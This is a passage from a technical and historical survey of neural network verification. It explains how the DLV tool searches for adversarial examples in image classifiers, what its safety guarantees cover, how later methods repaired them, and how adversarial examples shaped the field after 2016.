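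A program that checks only labels can miss a failure even with steps shorter than 0.133. With steps of 0.13, the search visits 0.26 and 0.39, where the margins are 0.1 and 0.85. Both points are labelled correctly, but the failure lies between them. A margin of 0.1 guarantees the label for only 0.007 on either side, so a program that uses the margins can detect that part of the gap is uncovered and search there more finely. Steps of 0.13 prove robustness only if the margin is at least 0.975 at every point visited. A program that checks only labels would find this failure with any step below 0.067, the width of the mislabelled stretch, but nobody knows that width beforehand.

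Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, turned this argument into a general rule. The team included three of DLV's creators. Let τ be the spacing of a grid, g the lead of the predicted class at a grid point, and ħ₁ and ħ₂ the Lipschitz constants for the scores of the predicted class and a rival. For L∞ distance, the label cannot change within half a step of the grid point if

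τ ≤ 2g / (ħ₁ + ħ₂)

for every rival class. In the example the margin's constant of 15 takes the place of ħ₁ + ħ₂, and g = 1 gives the limit of 0.133. For L2 distance, τ√n replaces τ, where n is the number of input values. For a digit with 784 pixels, √n is 28, so the grid must be 28 times finer for the same constants.

The rule also limits the error in measuring pointwise robustness. The nearest adversarial example may lie off the grid, but some grid point is within half a step of it. If that grid point had the original label, the rule would guarantee the same label for everything within half a step, including the adversarial example, which has a different label by definition. So the grid point must be adversarial too, and the closest adversarial grid point is at most half a step further from the input than the nearest adversarial example.

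Wu (2020), in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, notes that a Lipschitz constant can guarantee the minimality that DLV had to assume. Zakrzewski had already combined a grid with a Lipschitz constant to check networks for fuel gauges, but those had few inputs. For a large image classifier, the constants may be too big to help. The bound that Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet would require a grid much finer than the 256 brightness levels of a stored image.

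ReluVal, which *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* groups with DLV, avoids the problem by bounding the output over a whole box of inputs. In the example, for x between 0.2 and 0.4, it bounds the margin between −2 and 4. These bounds don't show whether the box is safe, so ReluVal tests the midpoint, x = 0.3, and finds the failure. If it had found no failure there, it would have split the box in two and bounded each half. For x between 0 and 0.2, all three ReLUs are inactive, so the bounds immediately prove that m = 1. ReluVal discards a box only after proving it safe, so it needs no assumption about what lies between the points it tests.

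Changing the network can also remove the gaps. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) puts a rounding step in front of the network, which maps every input to one of a finite set of values. Checking all of those values gives an exact answer for the network with its rounding step. If the example network rounded its input to the nearest multiple of 0.2, an input of 0.3 would become 0.2 or 0.4, and the failure would disappear. The method suits the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have few inputs and were trained on a look-up table that already has a grid, but images have too many inputs for it.

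### From one layer to the next

Huang and colleagues search the hidden layers because they expect deeper layers to represent an image's content more explicitly, until a linear classifier can separate the classes. An important change to the image might then alter only a few hidden values, even if it alters many pixels.

When the search moves from layer k − 1 to layer k, the new region, mapped back to layer k − 1, must cover the old one. The network also maps the two ends of each old step to two activations in layer k, and a chain of new steps must lead from one to the other. If every old step has such a chain, the new manipulations refine the old ones.

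By Theorem 3, safety with respect to manipulations in layer k in this case implies safety with respect to manipulations in layer k − 1. Suppose the label changed across a step in layer k − 1. The chain in layer k joins activations with the same two labels, so the label would also have to change somewhere along the chain. Therefore, if the label doesn't change on any ladder in layer k, it doesn't change across any step in layer k − 1.

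A similar argument applies to whole regions. Every activation in the earlier layer's region leads to one in the later layer's region, and the output depends only on the later activation. If the later region is entirely safe, the earlier one is too. Proving that the region in any one layer is safe would therefore prove safety for the image, but the proof again requires minimal steps in that layer.

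The one-input network shows what a deeper search can gain. Its hidden layer has three neurons, which output

h1 = ReLU(x − 0.2), h2 = ReLU(x − 0.3) and h3 = ReLU(x − 0.4).

The input step from 0.2 to 0.4 takes the hidden layer from (0, 0, 0) to (0.2, 0.1, 0). If steps in the hidden layer change each value by at most 0.1, one chain between these activations passes through (0.1, 0, 0). The margin there is 1 − 15 × 0.1 = −0.5. The input x = 0.3 produces this activation, so searching the hidden layer finds the failure that the input search missed.

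The search finds the failure because the hidden steps are finer. Input steps of 0.1 would also have found it, while a single hidden step from (0, 0, 0) to (0.2, 0.1, 0) would have missed it again. Huang and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar case, a two-input classifier where checking nine points in the input layer misses label changes that appear in the first hidden layer.

Searching a hidden layer can also raise false alarms. At (0.2, 0, 0) the margin is −2, but no input produces this activation, because an h1 of 0.2 requires x = 0.4, which makes h2 equal to 0.1. As x runs from −0.6 to 0.6, the three hidden values stay within 0 to 0.4, 0 to 0.3 and 0 to 0.2. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 has 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 points in that box, and only five of them correspond to an input. A changed label in a hidden layer therefore counts as an adversarial example only if DLV can find an input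 that produces the activation.

### The program

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *DLV (Deep Learning Verification)*, released the program as Python code that works with networks built in the Keras library. The user supplies a network and an image and sets the following:

- the layer in which to start;
- the largest number of dimensions to change there;
- a step size s and a number of steps m, so that a value a may range from a − s·m to a + s·m;
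- a precision ε for the comparison between layers;
- the number of dimensions in each feature, a small group that DLV changes together;
- the type of search.

DLV then works as follows.

1. Run the network on the image and record the activation in every layer.
2. In the starting layer, choose the dimensions to change, which fixes the region and the steps.
3. Follow the ladders through the region and check the label at each rung.
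4. If a label differs from the original one, report an adversarial example and stop.
5. Otherwise, report that the network is safe in this layer for this region and these steps.
6. Choose a region and steps in the next layer that cover and refine the current ones, and return to point 3.

The search ends when it finds a misclassification, finishes the output layer or another layer chosen in advance, or runs out of time. A report of safety applies only to the manipulations used, because DLV does not check that they are minimal.

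DLV uses the SMT solver Z3 for the parts that require algebra, giving it small problems in linear arithmetic about particular layers and activations. Scheibler and colleagues, in their work on the cart and pole, instead gave their solver one formula for the whole network. In one type of problem, Z3 checks whether a layer's region contains an activation, reachable by the permitted steps, that changes the label. In another, it looks for an image that produces a given activation. DLV then runs the network on that image to get the label.

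Z3 also checks whether the new steps refine the old ones. This formula is harder to check because it must hold for every activation in the old region. For each activation and each direction an old step can take, some chain of at most h new steps must reproduce the old step. If the formula fails, DLV automatically adjusts h, the step size and the number of steps until it holds.

Exact refinement would require the chain to land on the right activation, but steps of a fixed size rarely do. DLV therefore accepts a chain if the activation falls in the box between two consecutive rungs and those rungs are at most ε apart. In the one-input network, changing the input from 0.2 to 0.35 takes the hidden layer to (0.15, 0.05, 0), which no chain of 0.1 steps can reach. But this activation lies in the box between (0.1, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0.1, 0). These rungs are 0.14 apart in L2 distance, so DLV would accept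 the chain with ε = 0.15.

This approximation weakens Theorem 3. The proof relied on the chain ending at the same activation as the old step, and so with the same label. If the chain only passes near that activation, the activation could have a different label from the rungs on either side. DLV's default settings for image classifiers use ε = 1 and a step size of 1 in the starting layer.

### Finding the image behind an activation

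To check a hidden activation, DLV works back through the network one layer at a time until it reaches an image. If a layer is piecewise linear, as with ReLU, DLV uses Z3 to search for values in the previous layer that produce the required outputs. A sigmoid never takes the same value twice, so DLV applies its inverse directly. The values found at each layer must lie in that layer's region.

The two-input network from the first section has the hidden values h1 = ReLU(x1 + 1) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − 0.2), and its margin is 2 − h1 − 4·h2. Only the input (0.4, 0.4) produces the activation (1.4, 0.2), and its margin is −0.2. Many inputs produce (1.4, 0), since x1 must be 0.4 but x2 can be anything up to 0.2. They all have a margin of 0.6, because later layers depend only on the activation, so DLV can use whichever one Z3 returns. No input produces (1.4, −0.1), because a ReLU never outputs a negative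 number, so DLV discards it. If the input region had a half-width of only 0.3, DLV would also discard (1.4, 0.2).

Max-pooling layers discard information that the backward step has to fill in. DLV reuses the original image's values and replaces only the largest in each patch. If a patch held 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 and the pooled value should be 0.9, DLV changes the 0.8 to 0.9.

Many combinations of hidden values match no image. The first hidden layer of the MNIST network that Huang and colleagues used has 21,632 values, all computed from 784 pixels, so the hidden values cannot vary independently. Discarding these combinations is safe because they never occur when the network runs.

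When DLV starts its search in a hidden layer, the user may not have specified any region of images. DLV can then accept any image that produces the activation and has the wrong label, however far it is from the original. Its default settings for image classifiers all start in a hidden layer, so someone has to measure the distance between the original and the accepted image afterwards.

### Making the search affordable

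No computer could work through a complete set of ladders in a layer with thousands of dimensions, so DLV first reduces the number of dimensions by keeping only those whose activations are furthest from the layer's average. If most values in a layer are near 0.2 and a few are near 5, it changes those few and holds the rest fixed during the search in that layer. Huang and colleagues argue that extreme activations carry the most explicit information about the image. For MNIST, DLV keeps at most 150 of the 21,632 dimensions, or 0.7%.

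Even 150 dimensions have too many combinations to search in full. With a step size of 1 and a single step in each direction, each value can go down by 1, stay the same or go up by 1, which gives 3¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁷¹, combinations. DLV therefore splits the dimensions into features, which it treats as independent. A feature of five dimensions has 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so 30 features have 30 × 243 = 7,290 in total.

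The table gives the same calculation for the default settings of the four image classifiers. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images, and VGG16 is a 16-layer ImageNet network with 138 million weights.

| Network | Starting layer | Dimensions | Features | Combinations, all dimensions together | Combinations, one feature at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 150 | 30 | 10⁷¹ | 7,290 |
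| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 500 | 100 | 10²³⁸ | 24,300 |
| GTSRB | 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 10⁴⁷⁷ | 48,600 |
| VGG16 (ImageNet) | 2 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 10⁹⁵⁴² | 972,000 |

Huang and colleagues justify the split with the idea that natural images combine many simpler structures, each of which varies in only a few ways. The split assumes that these structures are independent, and the search can fail when they are not. Suppose two hidden values u and v belong to different features, both start at 0, and the margin is 1.5 − u − v. Raising either value alone by 1 leaves a margin of 0.5, but raising both by 1 reduces it to −0.5 and changes the label. A search that tests each feature separately from the original activation would miss this change.

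In practice, DLV lets changes to different features build up. The single-path search manipulates the features one at a time in a fixed order. In the example, the search finds the failure if it keeps the increase in u while changing v. If it keeps a decrease in u instead, the margin is 2.5 and no permitted change to v can alter the label. One path tests very few of the possible combinations, so it cannot establish that the others are safe.

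The multi-path search uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method better known from board-game programs. It builds a tree of possible choices, tries random continuations, and uses the results to decide which branches to explore further. Huang and colleagues note that the search converges with infinitely many samples. With a limited number, it usually finds a better answer than a single path but still leaves most of the tree unexplored.

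In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) developed this search into a two-player game. One player chooses a feature of the image, found with a standard image-processing method, and the other chooses which of the feature's pixels to change and whether to lighten or darken them. A round ends when the image gets the target label or leaves the permitted region. The reward for an adversarial example is 1 divided by its distance from the original, so closer examples score higher. The game uses only the network's outputs, so it can test a network whose weights are secret.

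Like any attack, Monte Carlo tree search gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Wu and colleagues added a second search to find a lower bound, using the A* algorithm, which always extends the most promising partial path and never overestimates the distance still to go. If A* has ruled out every adversarial grid point closer than some distance, that distance is a lower bound for the grid. When the grid is fine enough for the Lipschitz rule to hold, subtracting half a grid step gives a lower bound in L∞ distance for all inputs, including those between grid points.

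## What DLV found and how far its guarantee reaches

Huang and colleagues tried DLV on five networks, from a classifier of points in the plane to VGG16, using a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. DLV found misclassified images for all four image classifiers, but its reports of safety are harder to interpret.

### Nine points and a curve

The smallest network decides whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve. It has three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs and was more than 99% accurate after training on 5,000 points. Huang and colleagues chose the point (3.59, 1.11) and let each coordinate vary by up to 1 in either direction, which gives a square around the point. With a step size of 1, the search of the input layer checks only the chosen point and eight points on the edge of the square. All nine had the same label, so DLV reported that the network was safe for these steps, although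 part of the square has the other label.

DLV then moved to the first hidden layer, selected two of the 20 neurons, and let their values vary by about 3.6 and 3.5. One of the activations it tested had the other label, so the deeper search found the failure that the input search had missed. A finer input grid would also have been practical, because with only two inputs, steps of 0.1 across the square need just 441 points.

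### Digits and photographs

The MNIST network has 600,810 weights and an accuracy above 99%. DLV started in the first hidden layer, which has 21,632 values, and could raise or lower each selected value by 1. For most images it changed the label by altering fewer than 100 values, and for some fewer than 30. A search took up to several minutes.

Huang and colleagues also ran DLV with a limit of 40 values, and it reported safety in every layer up to the output. This is the most complete positive result in the paper, though they do not say how many images passed. Forty values are only 0.18% of the layer, but raising, lowering or not changing each one still gives 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹, combinations. If DLV split the values into its usual features of five, it had only 8 × 243 = 1,944 combinations to consider, so the result depends heavily on that split.

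On CIFAR-10, the researchers raised the limit for one photograph in stages from 25 values to 145. DLV reported safety until the last stage, when the network labelled the image "truck". With a limit of 500 values, DLV took from a few seconds to 20 minutes to find misclassified versions of other photographs. People could see the changes in these images.

### Road signs

For the German traffic signs, Huang and colleagues used the multi-path search, which tries different orders of changes. DLV took about 20 minutes to alter a stop sign so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30, with 79% confidence. It took only seconds to alter a sign for a speed limit of 80 so that the network classified it as 30, with 99% confidence.

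VGG16 has 3,211,264 values in the layer where the search began. DLV altered 6,346 of them, or 0.2%, to make the network label a photograph of a street sign as a "bird house". For another street sign, DLV could alter up to 20,000 values, found no way to change the label, and reported the image safe. Huang and colleagues suggest that more complex changes would be needed to fool the network on that image. But they used the single-path search here, so the report of safety is no stronger evidence than any failed attack.

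*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* says DLV scales to networks such as VGG16 despite its high complexity. DLV can search for misclassified images on networks of this size, but nobody has used it to rule out every adversarial example around an ImageNet photograph.

### How good an attack is it?

Huang and colleagues compared DLV with the fast gradient sign method and the saliency-map attack on 500 random MNIST images. DLV used the single-path search, starting from the first hidden layer. Each method's averages in the table cover only the images on which it succeeded.

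| Method | Setting | Success rate | Average L2 | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign | ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Gradient sign | ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Gradient sign | ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV | up to 75 values | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV | up to 150 values | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV | up to 450 values | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Saliency map | θ = 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
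| Saliency map | θ = 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

These distances make sense only as averages per pixel. Changing 60% of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.4 gives an ordinary L2 distance of almost 9, but the root-mean-square change per pixel is about 0.31, close to the 0.32 in the table.

Huang and colleagues compare the methods at their highest success rates, where the saliency-map attack makes the smallest changes and DLV the second smallest. DLV does worse at lower settings. The gradient sign method with ε = 0.2 fooled the network on more images than DLV did with 75 values, and with a smaller average L2 change. DLV does better on L1 distance because it changes fewer pixels. DLV took one to two minutes per image. The saliency-map attack took about ten minutes but tried all ten classes, so Huang and colleagues consider the two similar in speed. The gradient sign method was the fastest.

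All of these changes are large. Szegedy and colleagues had reduced a different MNIST network to 0% accuracy with a root-mean-square change of 0.058, about a fifth of DLV's 0.27.

DLV's multi-path search can find a closer adversarial example than the saliency-map attack, though the evidence is a single image of a 7. The saliency-map attack got the image misclassified as a 3 at an L2 distance of 0.17. DLV searched the pixels directly and got the same misclassification at 0.14, but such a search may take longer.

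The table also shows that a failed DLV search is weak evidence of robustness. With a limit of 75 values, DLV found no misclassified version of 47.7% of the images. The saliency-map attack failed on only 1%, so if both methods had the same 500 images, at least 46.7% of them had a misclassified version that DLV missed. The saliency-map attack's average L2 change was smaller than DLV's, so those versions were not especially far from the original images. The misses don't mean that DLV malfunctioned, because the missed versions could lie outside the region it searched.

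### What "safe" would have to mean

According to the abstract of the DLV paper, the method is guaranteed to find adversarial examples, if they exist, "for the given region and family of manipulations". The guarantee covers only that region and those manipulations.

The literature describes this guarantee in confusing terms. Huang and colleagues call their method sound, and complete if the steps are minimal. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* calls it complete, and sound if the steps are minimal. The two descriptions agree that a report of safety depends on minimal steps. In the usual sense of the word, DLV is sound only under certain conditions. A report of safety proves local robustness for a neighbourhood of images if:

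- every step is minimal, so no other label can hide between its two ends;
- the values that the search holds fixed do not matter for any image in the neighbourhood;
- the features are independent, so that testing them separately misses no harmful combination;
- the steps in each layer exactly reproduce those in the layer before.

The curve experiment breaks the condition on minimal steps, because the other label lay between the nine points. Huang and colleagues appeal to the discrete grey levels of stored images, and they question whether an exact solver such as Reluplex gains anything by treating pixel values as continuous. This is a reasonable defence for a search that moves one grey level at a time, but most of DLV's image searches started in a hidden layer, and when it searched the pixels of the 7, a step took a pixel from black to white and skipped the 254 levels in between.

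Goodfellow and Papernot credited DLV with handling much larger networks than the first verifier of this kind, but objected that it assumes only some hidden units are relevant to each input. DLV could therefore miss an adversarial example that works by changing one of the units it ignores. They concluded that DLV cannot give an absolute guarantee.

The two-input network from the first section shows how this happens. Its margin is 2 − h1 − 4·h2, and the origin produces the hidden values (1, 0). Inputs within an L∞ distance of 0.4 from the origin can raise h1 to 1.4 and h2 to 0.2. A search that discards h2 finds a lowest margin of 0.6, and one that discards h1 finds 0.2. Both searches would report safety, but the input (0.4, 0.4) raises h1 and h2 together and has a margin of −0.2. A search that keeps both values but tests each separately would also miss this input.

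In the MNIST network, holding values fixed leaves a serious gap in the guarantee. The first hidden layer has 21,632 values, or 26 × 26 × 32, which fits a design with 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels. If that is the design, each pixel away from the border affects 9 × 32 = 288 hidden values. A search that changes 40 values and holds the rest fixed does not cover even a slight change to one such pixel, so the reported safety through all layers gives very little assurance about nearby images.

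DLV selects the values furthest from the layer's average, which need not be the ones that most influence the label. Huang and colleagues also tried selecting values by derivatives, but this was less effective in their experiments. Either rule may be a good way to find failures, but proving that none exist would require showing that the discarded values cannot affect the label.

DLV does not require exact reproduction between layers because exact calculations tended to produce very small steps, which made the search take an unacceptable amount of computation.

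Most of these compromises are due to the amount of computation that verification requires. Huang and colleagues write in their conclusion that verification is exponential in the number of features and has "prohibitive complexity for larger images". DLV could run on VGG16 because it left most of the neighbourhood unexplored.

### Repairing the guarantee

Several of DLV's creators later developed methods that address these weaknesses. The feature-guided search of Wicker and colleagues changes pixels directly, so it discards no hidden units. They tested it on the winning entry in a competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard photographs. The network was over 90% accurate, but changing an average of 4.85 of an image's 37,632 input values was enough to change its answer. The search took 0.3 seconds per image. In some cases, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light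 as green.

On MNIST, the same search changed 14.1 pixels on average when given a minute per image. This was better than two optimised versions of the saliency-map attack, which changed 17 and 20, but the Carlini and Wagner attack needed only 8.5.

Wicker and colleagues also state conditions under which their search would prove safety. It would have to explore the whole game, which they estimate at roughly 1000²⁰ states for small images and 50,000¹⁰⁰ for ImageNet photographs. The grid must also be fine enough, and their rule for L1 distance is

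τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ,

where τ is the step, ħ is a Lipschitz constant, and ℓ is the smallest difference in the network's confidence in a class between an input with that label and any input with another label.

No positive step satisfies this rule. Two inputs on opposite sides of a boundary between labels can be arbitrarily close, and a Lipschitz network's confidence is then almost the same at both, so the smallest difference is zero. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images, which would give a positive number but no proof.

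Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by using the network's lead at each grid point instead of one number for all inputs. If a valid Lipschitz constant is known, their grid rule repairs the condition on minimal steps, with an error of at most half a step in L∞ distance. Tight constants are hard to estimate, so they assume one exists and choose the step size in advance. The guarantee therefore still rests on an assumption unless someone checks the chosen step against a valid constant.

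The condition is also demanding. For a digit and L2 distance, it requires 28τ ≤ 2g/(ħ₁ + ħ₂), where τ is the step, g is the lead, and ħ₁ and ħ₂ are the constants for the two classes. The lead is a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1. With a step of one grey level, 1/255, the two constants can therefore add up to at most 18, even when the network is completely certain. Wu and colleagues show an example of a failure in which a traffic sign's label changes from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight" at an L2 distance of 0.88.

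Reachability analysis means finding the highest and lowest output that a network can produce over a whole region. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a version based on global optimisation that works for every Lipschitz-continuous network, whatever its layer types. This version needs neither minimal steps nor a selection of hidden units.

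Yang and colleagues, who include DLV's first author, approach the same problem differently, improving on interval bounds by also tracking the formula behind each neuron's value. Suppose x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and a network computes y1 = x1 + x2, y2 = x1 − x2 and z = y1 + y2. Intervals alone put y1 between 0 and 2, y2 between −1 and 1, and therefore z between −1 and 3. Keeping the formulas shows that z = 2·x1, which lies between 0 and 2.

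On an MNIST network with 1,800 ReLUs, this method proved robustness for one image at a setting of 0.3 in about 11 minutes. Plain intervals proved nothing at any setting tested, and the exact solver Planet, written by Ehlers, ran out of time. The proof covers every image in a narrow region where only pixels with a brightness of at least 0.7 can change, and they can only become brighter, so the setting is not an L∞ distance in the usual sense.

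Yang and colleagues warn that the exact solvers Reluplex and Planet may return wrong answers because they use rounded arithmetic. In one of their 25 test problems, Reluplex reported an adversarial example when it ran alone and none when it started from their bounds. Unless their table contains a misprint, one of these answers is wrong.

### DLV beside complete verifiers

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* comes closest to an independent comparison. It runs DLV alongside complete verifiers such as Reluplex and Planet on a network with two hidden layers of two units each. All sixteen methods correctly reported that the property holds, and DLV was among the fastest, with a recorded time of 0.0000 seconds.

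This result comes from the survey's simplified rewrite of DLV, not the original program. The rewrite changes one hidden value at a time and uses interval bounds where the original used an SMT solver. It can report that a property holds only if the interval bounds prove it before the search begins, so the ladders played no part in its correct answer. It also accepts only networks with a single output, so the survey left it out of the MNIST comparison.

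The rewrite is sound because it never treats an unsuccessful search as a proof. If the bounds are inconclusive and the search finds no counterexample, the rewrite returns "violated", even though the property may be true.

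## Whether the research record shows a change of direction

DLV, Reluplex and Planet all appeared between October 2016 and the end of 2017, and researchers used all three to check inputs close to a given one. The research record only partly supports the idea that adversarial examples turned verification away from controllers. Later authors do cite the attacks as a reason for their work, but one team seems to have posed a question much like local robustness before 2013, and researchers never stopped using controllers as test cases.

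### From robot arms to photographs

Neural networks are difficult to use in safety-related applications because engineers can hardly rule out misbehaviour. Pulina and Tacchella (2010) wanted to remove this obstacle in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their test case was a network that predicted the position of the end of a six-jointed industrial robot arm from its joint angles. They had to prove that the prediction always stayed within certain bounds.

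The case was tiny. A researcher at Intel Labs went through it in a blog post, decomposition.al's *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016). The network had three hidden units and 141 training examples, and anyone who knew the angles could have worked out the position without machine learning. (Ehlers's figure of six nodes presumably includes three outputs.)

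Pulina and Tacchella also anticipated part of adversarial training. Their verifier checked a simplified version of the network, so some of the failures it found did not occur in the real one. They added these false alarms to the training set, reasoning that these marked weak spots, and the retrained network's outputs stayed closer to the safe range. They described a second tool in *NeVer* (2011), again citing safety-related applications as the reason.

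Seven years after the robot arm work, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs that describe the aircraft and an approaching intruder. It either reports no conflict, so the aircraft can keep its course, or advises a turn. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the network always reports no conflict when the intruder is far enough away, and never does so when the intruder is close and on a collision course. They also proved local robustness, meaning that small changes to certain inputs leave the advice unchanged, but this was one of several properties in the paper.

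Other work from 2017 was just as varied. In *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess computed the largest input change that a classifier tolerates, with noisy or manipulated sensors in self-driving cars in mind. Lomuscio and Maganti studied whether a ReLU network can ever produce a given output, and pole balancing was one of their test problems.

The table sets these papers beside the ones discussed in earlier sections.

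| Paper | Network | Property | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulina and Tacchella, 2010 | Robot arm (position) | Output stays within bounds | Safety-related use |
| Pulina and Tacchella, follow-up | Robot arm (forces) | Output stays close to that of nearby examples | Safety-related use |
| Scheibler and colleagues, 2015 | Cart and pole | No unsafe state at step k | Safe control |
| Bastani and colleagues, 2016 | Digits, photographs | Distance to a change of label (estimated) | Adversarial examples |
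| Huang and colleagues, 2016 | Digits, photographs, road signs | Same label throughout a region | Adversarial examples, self-driving cars |
| Katz and colleagues, 2017 | Aircraft collision avoidance | Rules for the advice, local robustness | Safe control, adversarial examples |
| Ehlers, 2017 | Vehicle collisions, digits | Several, including labels near known images | Lack of a complete specification |
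| Cheng and colleagues, 2017 | Images, robot manoeuvres | Largest tolerated change | Noisy or manipulated sensors |
| Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017 | Pole balancing and others | Whether an output is reachable | Unwanted outputs |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2017 | Digits | Exact distance to a chosen wrong label | Judging attacks and defences |
| Tjeng and colleagues, 2017 | Digits, photographs | Share of images with no adversarial example | Adversarial examples |
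| Wu and colleagues, 2018 | Digits, photographs, road signs | Bounds on the distance to an adversarial example | Adversarial examples |

Every network in the table from before 2016 models or controls a machine. From 2016, most of the networks classify images, and nearly every paper includes a property about inputs close to a given one. The table covers only twelve well-known papers, and a list drawn up with adversarial examples in mind will favour papers about them. Still, the difference between the earlier and later papers is large, and its timing is consistent with adversarial examples having prompted the change.

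### Local safety before adversarial images

Goodfellow and Papernot credit a 2010 paper by Pulina and his colleague with the first system for showing that a network's output class stays constant across a chosen neighbourhood. If they are right, verification researchers had a way to check local robustness three years before anyone reported an adversarial image.

The 2010 case study does not fit this description. The robot-arm network predicted a position instead of a class, and the bounds on its output applied everywhere, not only near a particular input. The Intel researcher saw this as a limitation and could not tell what safety would mean for a classifier.

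A follow-up paper by the same two researchers, *Challenging SMT solvers to verify neural networks*, comes much closer. The blog post describes it after only a quick look, so the details are uncertain. Pulina and Tacchella apparently accept that bounds on the output are a weak property, since an engineer can simply clamp the output to the permitted range. They then consider something they call local safety. If x is a training example with the recorded output y, it seems to require that

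if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ d, then ‖f(x′) − y‖ ≤ e,

where f is the network, x′ is any other input, and d and e are small distances. Local robustness has the same first half. The second half changes from "the output is close to y" to "the label is the same", which suits a classifier. The new test network predicted forces and torques in a robot arm from the positions and velocities of its joints, so it still had no labels.

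Goodfellow and Papernot were probably right that this team had posed a question about neighbourhoods, but they seem to have attributed it to the wrong paper and described it in terms of classes. Researchers evidently did not need adversarial images to think that a network should behave steadily near known examples. In 2011, though, it was reasonable to expect a well-trained network to do so. The attack experiments that began in 2013 showed otherwise, which gave people a much stronger reason to check.

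### How the attacks reached the verifiers

Bastani and colleagues refer to the discovery by Szegedy and colleagues in the first sentence of their paper, and none of their 23 references is a paper on formal verification. They came to the problem through machine learning but encoded the network as constraints, much as a verification researcher would.

Katz and colleagues adopted this definition of robustness within a year. They cite Bastani and colleagues for it, but criticise their method for verifying only an approximation of the property. Early in their introduction, they also cite Szegedy and colleagues as evidence that networks can react wrongly to slight changes. By then, the definition had moved from a paper on attacks to a paper on measurement, and then to a tool for formal proof.

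Huang and colleagues connected adversarial examples to verification more directly. Their abstract opens with adversarial perturbations, and they use these to argue for automated verification, which they describe as little studied for machine learning.

The Reluplex team may provide the best evidence of a turn, because its work began with aircraft. Later in 2017 it published *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, which devoted a whole paper to a property that had previously been one of several. The paper's argument starts from attacks. Many of the best networks are highly vulnerable, and attackers can exploit this in the real world. Autonomous vehicles that use such networks are therefore at risk, so it is desirable to verify that the networks are robust.

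The Intel researcher's blog records one reader's views at the time. In September 2016 the blogger found bounds on a network's output "kind of boring", thought local safety might be a good place to start with classifiers, and was already thinking about closeness because of adversarial examples. Two months later, in decomposition.al's *Thoughts on "Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks"* (2016), the blogger explained that the earlier paper had left a wish for more interesting properties, then discussed DLV. By May 2017, the blogger's group at Intel was sponsoring the Reluplex team, according to decomposition.al's *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017). One person's reading is a small piece of evidence, but it wasn't reconstructed later to fit a story. The evidence is also mixed, since the group was sponsoring work on safety-critical systems in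 general.

Introductions written later support the simple story more strongly but deserve less weight. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) argues from the fragility that Szegedy and others had found to the need for formal guarantees of robustness. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for the verification language Vehicle, also traces the problem to Szegedy and colleagues. By then, papers on the subject usually opened this way, so these introductions reveal little about why people started in 2016. The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) instead begins the history with Pulina and Tacchella in 2010, and lists robustness alongside safety and equivalence as properties one might verify.

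DeepMind (2019) observed that most work on rare failures had dealt with supervised learning, largely image classification, and called for extending this work to agents that act in safety-critical settings.

### Very few people to redirect

The discovery of adversarial examples redirected few researchers, because hardly anyone had been taking neural network verification in another direction. Katz and colleagues report that, before Reluplex, dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Goodfellow and Papernot wrote in 2017 that verifying robustness to adversarial examples was still in its infancy.

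Much of the change therefore looks like growth. The references of Bastani and colleagues show no connection to the earlier work on controllers, so they do not appear to have left that subject to work on images. A small group of researchers had been checking controllers, and a larger group then began studying a different question, so the share of work on controllers could fall a long way even if nobody abandoned the subject.

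Research on verifying controllers continued. Lomuscio and Maganti returned to pole balancing two years after Scheibler and colleagues had struggled with it, and the ARCH competition, which Sasaki and colleagues describe, still includes controller problems every year. CORA, the only tool to verify the cart and pole there in 2026, also entered that year's competition for network verifiers, whose results list thirteen tools. Its developers describe checking an image classifier and checking a controller over time as two uses of the same software, so a team can do both.

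### Cars, ReLUs and better classifiers

Other things changed in the same years, and some of them would have brought people to verification without any attacks.

Self-driving cars explain why verification seemed urgent, but they do not by themselves explain why so many researchers chose local robustness. Katz and colleagues name autonomous vehicles beside ACAS Xu as their reason for wanting guarantees, and Huang and colleagues consider both networks that recognise objects for a car and networks that steer it directly. But a researcher worried about cars could just as well try to prove that a car never gets too close to the one in front. Concern about cars also overlaps with concern about adversarial examples, since an adversarial road sign is alarming largely because a car might act on it.

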